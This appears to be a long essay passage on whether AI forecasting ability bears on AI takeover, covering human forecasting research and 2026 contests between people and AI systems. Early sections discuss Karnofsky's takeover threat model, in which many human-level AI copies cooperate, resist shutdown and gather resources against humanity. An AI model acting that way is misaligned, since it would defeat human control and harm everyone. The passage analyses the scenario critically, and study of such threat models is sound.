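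However, some steps towards power allow no second attempt, because a failure would warn everyone else. If the first failure in the ten-step plan led rivals to block the rest, the chance of success would stay at 35%. Superhuman strategic prediction would be most valuable for one-shot decisions like these, where the outcome depends on how other people react.

Unlike the weather, rivals can also make corrections. One commenter pointed out that a less intelligent opponent can cancel out a small disturbance if it watches closely and responds quickly. An opponent can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. If someone chooses at random in rock, paper, scissors, a superintelligence will on average win a third of the games, lose a third and draw the rest. But this works only because no move is better than the others. A small army can hide its plans by choosing its route at random, but that doesn't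 make it any stronger.

Persuasion may also require less foresight than it seems to. Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence would help much with manipulating people, just as they think it helps little with taking a bone from a dog. One commenter replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting the bone, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. This takes some understanding of what dogs like, but no detailed prediction of what the dog will do.

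### More AIs instead of better ones

AIs might not need to be better than people at anything to overpower them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together against it. He considers only whether they could succeed and sets aside why they might try.

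His estimate of their number starts from the fact that training an AI takes much more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI, in around 2036, takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run copies for a total of

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

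That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the number of working-age people. The AIs could then earn money to rent more chips, and could find ways to run more copies on each chip. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) call this prospect an AI "population explosion".

This argument doesn't need superhuman prediction, because it assumes that the AIs are no better than people. Adding more AIs wouldn't necessarily make their predictions much better. Averaging many independent forecasts removes most of the random error, but copies of one AI would tend to make the same mistakes. If half of their average squared error came from mistakes they all shared, averaging a million copies would still leave that half. The copies would also face the same irreducible error as everyone else.

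Karnofsky's argument instead requires that AIs can cooperate with each other, keep running when people try to shut them down, and acquire resources in the physical world. He doesn't think a balance of power between companies or governments would prevent a takeover if AIs on every side worked together, because the outcome would then depend on the total resources of AIs compared with those of people. The assumption that AIs would cooperate in this way is a strong one, and it is where he disagrees most with Barak and Edelman. They expect AI tools to strengthen the human side, while in his scenario many of those tools would work against it.

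*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions several of the scenario's practical steps. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ calculations would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly economic output. The price would have to fall a hundredfold to reach $100 billion, roughly what one forecast expects a developer to be willing to spend by 2040.

Managing the AIs would be difficult too. A trading company that suddenly gained a million employees would have to decide what each should do and who should supervise them. The response suggests that scientific research might be easier to divide up, and that more capable AIs could manage the others. But new products would still have to go through physical testing and regulatory approval, which could take longer than the first developer's lead, predicted in the response to last six months to two years.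 Rival states would also have strong reasons to interfere. The response nevertheless describes an AI takeover as plausible and says the argument for one doesn't depend on there being hundreds of millions of AIs.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing it takes to train the first human-level AI. If training took only 10²⁷ calculations and running a copy still took 10¹⁴ a second, the same sum would give about 300,000 copies for a year. That is closer to the workforce of a very large company than to that of a large country. The developer would probably have other chips and could buy more. But until it used them to run more copies, 300,000 AIs with ordinary human abilities would be much less of a threat to the rest of the world than 300 million. An argument for a takeover soon after such an AI appeared would have to rely more on each copy being better than a person at something,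 such as strategy, engineering or simply working faster.

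## Studies of people: whether intelligence brings better forecasts

A more intelligent AI would be better at long-range planning only if intelligence improves foresight. People differ in intelligence, so researchers can check whether more intelligent people forecast more accurately. Most of this research is about event forecasting, and much of it stems from Philip Tetlock's work.

### Tetlock's experts

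In the late 1980s, Tetlock began asking political professionals to estimate the probabilities of events up to five years ahead, such as whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev or whether apartheid in South Africa would end without violence. He published the results in 2005. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock's later remark that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

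The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, point out that the experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that long-term forecasting is "simply impossible", and ask how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century when it depended on whether the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male or female.

This is better evidence about knowledge and experience than about intelligence, because those are the main differences between political experts and newspaper readers. The experts may have done poorly because the events were unpredictable or because the experts were bad at judging probabilities. Tetlock found some evidence for the second explanation. Experts who drew on many small ideas, whom he called "foxes", were less overconfident than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory.

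### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament between university teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The agency chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before April 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers until a question closed.

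Mellers and colleagues analysed two years of forecasts by 743 people on 199 questions, using the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The average participant scored 0.30. Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* calculates that someone who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, scores 0.32.

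Luck can't explain most of the differences between forecasters. After the first 25 questions, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the gap between the two groups lasted for the rest of the two years. So political events a few months ahead are at least partly predictable, and some people predict them better than others.

The researchers measured intelligence with short reasoning tests. In one, Raven's matrices, people find the missing piece in a pattern of shapes. In another, they judge whether it follows that roses are flowers if all flowers have petals and roses have petals. It doesn't follow, even though roses are flowers. The table shows how strongly intelligence and other factors correlate with accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the factor predicts accuracy perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help at all.

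| Factor | Correlation with accuracy | Share of the differences in accuracy it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| How often someone updates a forecast | 0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent thinking before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 3% |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 | 1% |

A correlation of 0.22 is weak. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen forecasters will also be the more accurate about 57% of the time. But the correlation seems to be real. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a later tournament.

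The sample probably makes intelligence look less important than it is. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, and on one of the reasoning tests the average score was close to that of MIT students. Height helps a lot in basketball, but it predicts success less well among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. If intelligence varied twice as much in the general population as among these forecasters, and the relationship were otherwise the same, the correlation would rise from 0.22 to about 0.41.

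Intelligence also seemed to matter less as the tournament went on. The correlation between accuracy and the score on Raven's matrices was 0.22 for the first 50 questions and 0.10 for the last 50. Practice may have let people with lower scores catch up. If so, intelligence helps people learn forecasting sooner but adds less once they have learned it.

About a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy arose because more intelligent people updated their forecasts more often. Updating has a large effect because it lets forecasters use the latest news. When the researchers counted only each person's first forecast on a question, the benefit of updating disappeared. An AI could easily update thousands of forecasts every hour, which would probably improve its average score but wouldn't make its first forecasts more accurate.

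### Training, teams and superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to training and teams, so it could measure how much each improved their forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a training module of about 45 minutes that taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that such training improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each of the tournament's four years.

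After the first year, the project took the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts, for questions that were open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
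| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. It is hard to say how much of this was talent, because they also had excellent teammates and worked unusually hard. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. But they weren't just lucky in the first year. AI Impacts reports that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. If accuracy were pure luck, only about 2% would have.

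In the same year, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 for forecasts made in the first week of a question and 0.07 for those made in the last week, when most of the relevant news was already out. The scores differ mostly because events are easier to predict when they are close. Sotala mistakenly describes the change as an improvement from 0.25 after the first year to 0.07 after the second.

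The other claim is that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other people were 100 days ahead. AI Impacts traces it to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's popular book *Superforecasting*, not to a research paper. Tetlock later gave a different comparison, 400 days against about 80, based on another measure of accuracy. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021) makes a stronger claim, that superforecasters did better at any time up to 300 days ahead than users of the company's public website did 30 days ahead. However, the company sells superforecasters' predictions, and it also found a much smaller lead by another comparison, in which the public's error just before a question closed was similar to superforecasters' error 30 days earlier. Superforecasters clearly see further ahead than most people, but how much further depends on the comparison used.

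### Newer tests of forecasting skill

Some recent studies find a much stronger link with intelligence. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave people about 100 minutes of cognitive tests and asked them to predict future values of various statistics. The correlation between test scores and accuracy was about 0.7 in a group of 170 people and 0.67 in a second group of 1,194. At 0.67, if two people are picked at random, the one with the better test score is also the better forecaster about 73% of the time.

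The difference from the Good Judgment Project probably has several causes. The volunteers were probably more varied in ability, since the first group were recruited through Facebook instead of professional societies and research centres. They made their forecasts in surveys, so they had less opportunity to gain an advantage by following the news for months. Some of the tests, such as continuing a number series or revising a probability after new evidence, closely resemble forecasting. Carelessness may also contribute, because someone who rushes through everything will do badly on both the tests and the forecasts.

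One of the most informative tests, which takes only two or three minutes, checks whether people wrongly treat 9 chances in 100 as better than 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number. Scores on this test alone correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.5. The test can identify poor forecasters, but people who avoid the mistake aren't necessarily excellent ones. Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests give more information about people of below-average ability than about those at the top.

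*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from a group led by Mark Himmelstein, describes an hour-long test that combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. Its abstract reports that the test explains 75% of the differences in people's accuracy, and that understanding base rates (how often something usually happens) and updating on evidence improve forecasts beyond what general intelligence would predict. A piece with the same title on Telling the Future, written by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, describes an earlier version in which the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%.

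A third of known superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile on the newer version of the test. So being a superforecaster seems to depend partly on things an hour of testing doesn't measure, perhaps including the willingness to keep checking the news.

### When experience turns into skill

Kahneman and Klein argue that experts' intuitions are trustworthy only if both the field has stable patterns linking what people can observe to what happens next, and the experts have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those patterns. In their view, medicine and firefighting have fairly stable patterns, while long-term political events and individual share prices have almost none.

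The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier sorted professions by how well their experts perform. He placed weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges among the good performers, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. A weather forecaster can find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, while someone who makes one five-year political forecast at a time gets only eight results in a 40-year career.

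The Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers much better feedback than intelligence analysts usually get. They saw their own scores and a leaderboard, and they answered an average of 121 questions. The volunteers' success suggests that some of the analysts' difficulty comes from poor feedback rather than from the world being unpredictable. But it doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein's view of long-term forecasting, since most of the questions were about the next few months.

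A more intelligent forecaster might learn a pattern from fewer examples when feedback is rare, but intelligence can't help anyone find a pattern that doesn't exist. The benefit of intelligence therefore depends on the subject, and we may learn little about research foresight from evidence about elections. Many AI experiments come much closer to Kahneman and Klein's conditions than politics does, because they produce results quickly.

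### What Swedish conscripts show

Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence matters less over long horizons, and cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests as evidence. The average man scores about 5. Doctors average 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Members of parliament average 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Chief executives average 6.7 at companies with at least 250 employees and less at smaller ones.

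Barak and Edelman infer that leaders, who make decisions over longer periods and about more people, need less intelligence than professionals such as doctors. The heads of large companies earned about three times as much as doctors, so low pay can't explain why companies didn't hire more intelligent people.

But these averages show who gets a job, not how much intelligence helps someone do it. Medical schools, for example, select students largely by grades, which isn't how voters choose a mayor. The chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 at companies with 10–24 employees to 6.2 at medium-sized ones and 6.7 at the largest. Running a larger company involves more people and probably longer plans, so Barak and Edelman's explanation would lead us to expect scores to fall as companies get larger.

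AI Impacts objects that unpredictability reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but not necessarily the skill needed to perform as well as possible. If chief executives also need charisma, for example, companies may accept a less intelligent but more charismatic candidate.

Suppose each standard deviation of intelligence adds 3 points to a chief executive's performance and each standard deviation of charisma adds 8, while for doctors it's the other way round. Companies would then tend to hire charismatic people and hospitals intelligent ones, as in the Swedish data. But an AI ten standard deviations more intelligent than a human chief executive, and equally charismatic, would still be 30 points better if the benefit continued at the same rate. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, extra intelligence stops helping once a player plays perfectly. We can't tell from the Swedish scores whether running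 a company has a similar limit.

### From people to machines

A correlation among people doesn't show what would happen far beyond the human range of intelligence. Suppose forecasters' Brier scores average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If intelligence has a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, each standard deviation of intelligence improves the score by about 0.022. Extending that trend in a straight line gives perfect forecasts at about 14 standard deviations above average intelligence. If some forecasting error is irreducible, the trend must flatten before that point.

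Here are two curves that could describe a forecaster's expected score, where *x* is the number of standard deviations of intelligence above the average forecaster:

$$A(x) = 0.20 + 0.10\,e^{-0.22x} \qquad B(x) = 0.05 + 0.25\,e^{-0.088x}$$

Curves A and B have the same average and the same slope at *x* = 0, but the score never falls below 0.20 on A and can fall almost to 0.05 on B.

| Intelligence compared with the average forecaster | Curve A | Curve B |
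|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 0.355 | 0.348 |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 0.264 | 0.260 |
| 10 standard deviations above | 0.211 | 0.154 |
| 20 standard deviations above | 0.201 | 0.093 |

These curves would be hard to tell apart in a study of people. In a sample of 743, only about 17 people would be more than two standard deviations above average. The uncertainty in their average score would be about 0.02, several times the difference between the curves at that point. But for a machine far beyond the human range, forecasts could improve only modestly under one curve, while errors could fall by more than two-thirds under the other.

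The intelligence scale also stops making sense at ten standard deviations above the average. IQ tests rank people against other people, and only about one person in 10²³ would score that high. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so there is nobody to define what the score means. A single score would also hide any unevenness in an AI's abilities, which may be large. It could be far better than any person at mathematics and reading speed but only average at judging politicians.

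An AI might become a better forecaster than most people without becoming more intelligent, because some of what helps people forecast would be easy to give it. It could follow the news constantly, look up base rates for every question, and work in a team with copies of itself, though the copies would share many of the same mistakes.

The weak correlation between intelligence and forecasting accuracy in the Good Judgment Project makes it more plausible that AI could become much better at research while improving only slightly at event forecasting. The stronger correlations in newer studies make that somewhat less plausible, but they mostly reflect differences between poor and average forecasters. Neither result shows how well a superhuman AI could forecast. Testing AI systems and people on the same questions at least measures today's systems directly, without extrapolating from differences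 between people.

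## Forecasting contests between people and AI systems

For a fair contest, people and AI systems have to forecast events that haven't happened yet. Several papers have claimed, based on backtests, that AI matches superforecasters. In a backtest, a model answers old questions as if it didn't know the outcomes. But the model may have seen the answer during training, or its web search may find an article from after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus of 11 of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, doesn't accept such results as proof. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute instead run contests in which nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are submitted.

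### Ten professionals against ten bots

The most direct contest is Metaculus's FutureEval, which began in 2024. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on its site, face a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use AI models to research questions and submit forecasts. Developers enter their own bots, and Metaculus's *FutureEval*, an overview of the project, lists prizes of $175,000 a year.

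Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that the bots answered 297 questions in the spring season, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't earn a bot a place on the team.

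The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that time and couldn't see what the professionals had said. Because they started later, the bots may have had slightly fresher news than a professional who answered on the first day.

On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bot team gave probability *b* to what actually happened and the professionals gave it *p*, the bots' head-to-head score is

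$$100 \times \ln\frac{b}{p}$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
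| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first year, but almost the whole gap disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Wilson reports a statistical tie for summer in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 93.5% of the time. The table's range for summer follows approximately from that figure. The teams may still differ in skill, since a true lead of several points for either side would also fit the data.

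In the spring contest, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though there were too few of each kind to be confident about this.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The teams could still tie, probably because combining forecasts helped the bots more. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals had already read one another's forecasts, so each may have had much of the benefit of a team before Metaculus combined their answers.

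In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. An AI developer therefore couldn't count on many mediocre forecasters to make up for a lack of good ones.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete against hundreds of people. Metaculus publishes a new batch of topical questions each week and offers $5,000 in prizes. A season has about fifty questions, according to Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third.

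AI did better in the summer 2026 Cup. On August 20, with the contest still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

However, fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck. If the Cup had twenty equally good contenders and ten of them were bots, bots would take both of the top places about 24% of the time. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has no obvious reason to play down its success, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

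A high rank can also overstate a bot's skill. In spring 2026, a simple Metaculus bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 people, in the top 3%, but most entrants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot also ranked 33rd, in the bottom half.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on a larger pool of questions, with 500 in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites where many people have already bet on an event or estimated its probability.

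In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first among the AI entries, and the institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

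Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement, because many dataset questions mainly require looking up figures and working out how often something happens. AI systems had already caught up on dataset questions in May.

The uncertainty ranges overlap a lot, and the institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The comparison also relies on forecasts that 39 superforecasters made on a single day in July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty. Only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have been settled, while some AI systems have thousands of settled forecasts.

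Human forecasters have probably also improved since 2024, because they can now use AI. Metaculus's review describes a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, improved people's forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. A superforecaster with a 2026 assistant might do better than the 2024 baseline. The institute planned to ask superforecasters for new forecasts in autumn 2026.

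### Starting from the market's price

Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a market price for each market question, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due, so it is hard to tell how much of a good score comes from the forecaster. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, about what one would expect from a model that makes only small changes to the price. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions are look-up questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but anyone can check both points.

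A pseudonymous analyst calculated what the price is worth. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus uses ForecastBench's own index, which converts the Brier score to a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
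| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the test models did barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, they did much better, but they would have done better still by copying it. The superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". So the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters reflects how well each improved on the market's forecast.

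Very few sets of forecasts improved on the market price. Of 527 sets, 442 were clearly worse. After allowing for the number of entries, Dominus found none that was clearly better, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. This comparison is a little harsh because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the price ten days earlier. But three-quarters of the entries on the main leaderboard also scored no better than they would have by copying the earlier price.

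Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left forecasters little room to improve on them. The average entry did best relative to the market on questions priced close to 50%.

AI may find more room for improvement where the crowd's estimate is weaker. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared the start-up Samaya's forecasts of company earnings with those of Wall Street analysts, and Samaya won 40 of the 50 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 84,000 attempts. But companies often report slightly more than analysts expect, so a forecaster could win many of these comparisons by guessing a little higher than the analysts. The result also doesn't show that AI can forecast a war or an election better than a superforecaster can.

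Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal" well for questions that have a clear answer within a few weeks or months, but "beat" depends on the summer Cup and on small leads whose uncertainty ranges include zero. The results so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting events such as elections. They are also consistent with AI passing the human level as it continues to improve, in which case the forecast would prove wrong within a year or two.

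Parity with the best human forecasters still changes takeoff arguments substantially. An argument that needs an AI to forecast short-term events only as well as the best people no longer has to assume a future breakthrough in forecasting. Only arguments that require more than this need an explanation of where the additional foresight would come from.

### Whether more able models forecast better

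Researchers can study how ability affects forecasting more easily in AI models than in people, because they can give every model the same instructions and news. Metaculus does this with dozens of models. Each bot searches the web, follows the same prompt of about 30 lines, forecasts five times and submits a combination of the answers.

In its review, Metaculus estimates that the best models' peer score, which measures accuracy relative to other forecasters on the same questions, rises by about 0.9 points a month as newer models are released. In May 2026 the best of these simple bots was still about 16 points behind the professionals, roughly the gap between GPT-4o, released in 2024, and GPT-5.1. If the trend continued in a straight line, the simple bots would match the professionals around June 2027.

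ForecastBench shows a similar trend. In October 2025, the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extrapolating that trend gave a parity date of November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute reported likely parity in July 2026, a few months before the central date.

But release dates are only a rough guide to general ability. Newer models have usually had more training compute and score higher on general tests of ability, and a trend over time can't show which of these matters for forecasting. Newer models also know about more recent events, so some of their apparent gain in ability may come from fresher knowledge. Metaculus's review cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data went out of date. Letting the models look things up reduced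 the decline but didn't eliminate it.

Metaculus found clearer evidence by comparing eight pairs of bots. Both bots in a pair used the same model, but one reasoned for longer before answering, and it did better in all eight pairs. If longer reasoning made no difference, that would happen once in 256 times, although the pairs aren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 with standard reasoning and 11.3 with more. The difference equals more than seven months of progress at 0.9 points a month, and newer training data can't explain it.

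The link is weaker among the best models. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 8.6, below the older GPT-5.1. OpenAI's o3, which had led Metaculus's models in the second quarter of 2025, scored 8.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so luck may explain the order. Still, a newer model isn't guaranteed to forecast better.

AI systems have also gained less on people in forecasting than in some other skills. De Neufville used to doubt that language models could compete with good forecasters, partly because they hadn't produced insights at the edge of human knowledge. He changed his mind after they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Yet in forecasting, these systems have only matched the best people. One possible explanation is that event forecasting leaves less room for improvement above the human level. Another is that models get far less practice at it, because a program can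 check a proof immediately, while the result of an election may not be known for months.

### What tools and search add

In the bots that compete with professionals, software often called scaffolding determines what to search for, runs a model many times and combines the results. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information about each, discards irrelevant or outdated material, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then compares their reasoning and produces the final probability.

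In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolding beat simple bots based on the same models by 5 to 11 points per question. If models improve by 0.9 points a month, that lead equals about 6 to 12 months of progress in the models themselves. Metaculus puts it at around nine months. Alexander more recently estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

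Scaffolding used to matter less. Metaculus's simple bots came first in early 2025 and second in the following quarter, largely because they used the newest models. By spring 2026 most developers had switched to the newest models too, and the best of Metaculus's bots came 18th. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, based on answers from 39 developers, concludes that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses the newest models.

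Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026, so good scaffolding isn't necessarily expensive. In the autumn survey, prize winners ran a model about 28 times per question, compared with seven times for the others. The best bots were also more likely to calculate how often similar events had happened and to avoid extreme probabilities. A bot that gives 99% to something because it misread the question can lose a season's gains on that one question. Most of this evidence is correlational, so developers who do these things may simply be more careful in general.

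Evidence is mixed on whether search improves AI forecasts. In one live test in Metaculus's review, removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times as bad. But when Metaculus tested the same older model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven search arrangements, including no search, most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. More information probably doesn't help a model much unless it can use what it finds.

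De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. Few people would do that much work for one question out of fifty. An AI that wins this way has better information than its opponents but might not be better at judging the same evidence.

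This resembles the Good Judgment Project's finding that people's accuracy depended more on how often they updated their forecasts than on their intelligence. It also means that AI event forecasting could improve a lot without an intelligence explosion, if developers just build better tools.

### Conditional and causal questions

Someone choosing between two plans has to forecast what would happen under each, not just what will probably happen. Answering a conditional question requires this kind of forecast, for example how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins the next election.

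AI systems seem weaker at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the condition. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters, but declined to guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person. This is second-hand evidence about older models, and the institute is preparing a new test.

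Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead a planner. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 70% of the time if the economy is weak and 30% of the time if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 60% chance of being weak the following year, and a strong one has a 20% chance of becoming weak. The correct conditional forecasts are then

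$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{opposition wins}) = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{government wins}) = 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

In this example, the election has no effect on the economy. An opposition victory appears to harm it because a weak economy makes both an opposition victory and another weak year more likely. A planner needs to know how changing only the winner would change the economy, which is a causal question.

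Making separate forecasts for different starting conditions can bring the result closer to a causal answer. In the example, the chance of a weak economy is 60% under either winner if the economy starts out weak, and 20% under either winner if it starts out strong, so the false effect disappears. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Few people would want to make that many forecasts, but an AI could do it easily. At least one company already tries something like this, although Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method also can't correct for a condition that nobody thought to include.

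Causal forecasts are hard to score because only one of the alternatives happens. If an AI compares ten plans and carries out one, it never finds out whether its forecasts for the other nine were right. This also makes it hard to train a system to make such forecasts, whereas ordinary forecasting questions eventually get an answer the system can learn from.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what the decision causes. They can then compare an AI's skill at ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. The game is much simpler than real politics, but if AI did much worse on causal forecasts even there, it would probably struggle with them elsewhere.

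None of these contests tests strategic prediction. A forecast of Tesla's deliveries has no effect on how many cars Tesla delivers, so an AI could match superforecasters in every current contest and still be a poor strategist. Its difficulties with causal questions would matter less in AI research, where it could often test a change by training the same small model with and without it.

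## Estimates of how far forecasts could improve on the best humans

AI systems matched the best human forecasters in 2026. How much further they could improve depends on how much of the remaining error is avoidable. Nobody can measure this directly for world politics, so people have tried to estimate it from sport, films, chess and the history of forecasting.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

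In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor use forecasting to argue against a common picture of superintelligence, in which AI climbs past people on the same scale that puts people above other animals. They think people owe most of their abilities to tools. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Since people can use AI as a tool too, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI to help them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

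1. People have some important mental limitations, notably speed.
2. Speed matters in chess but not in most real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge.
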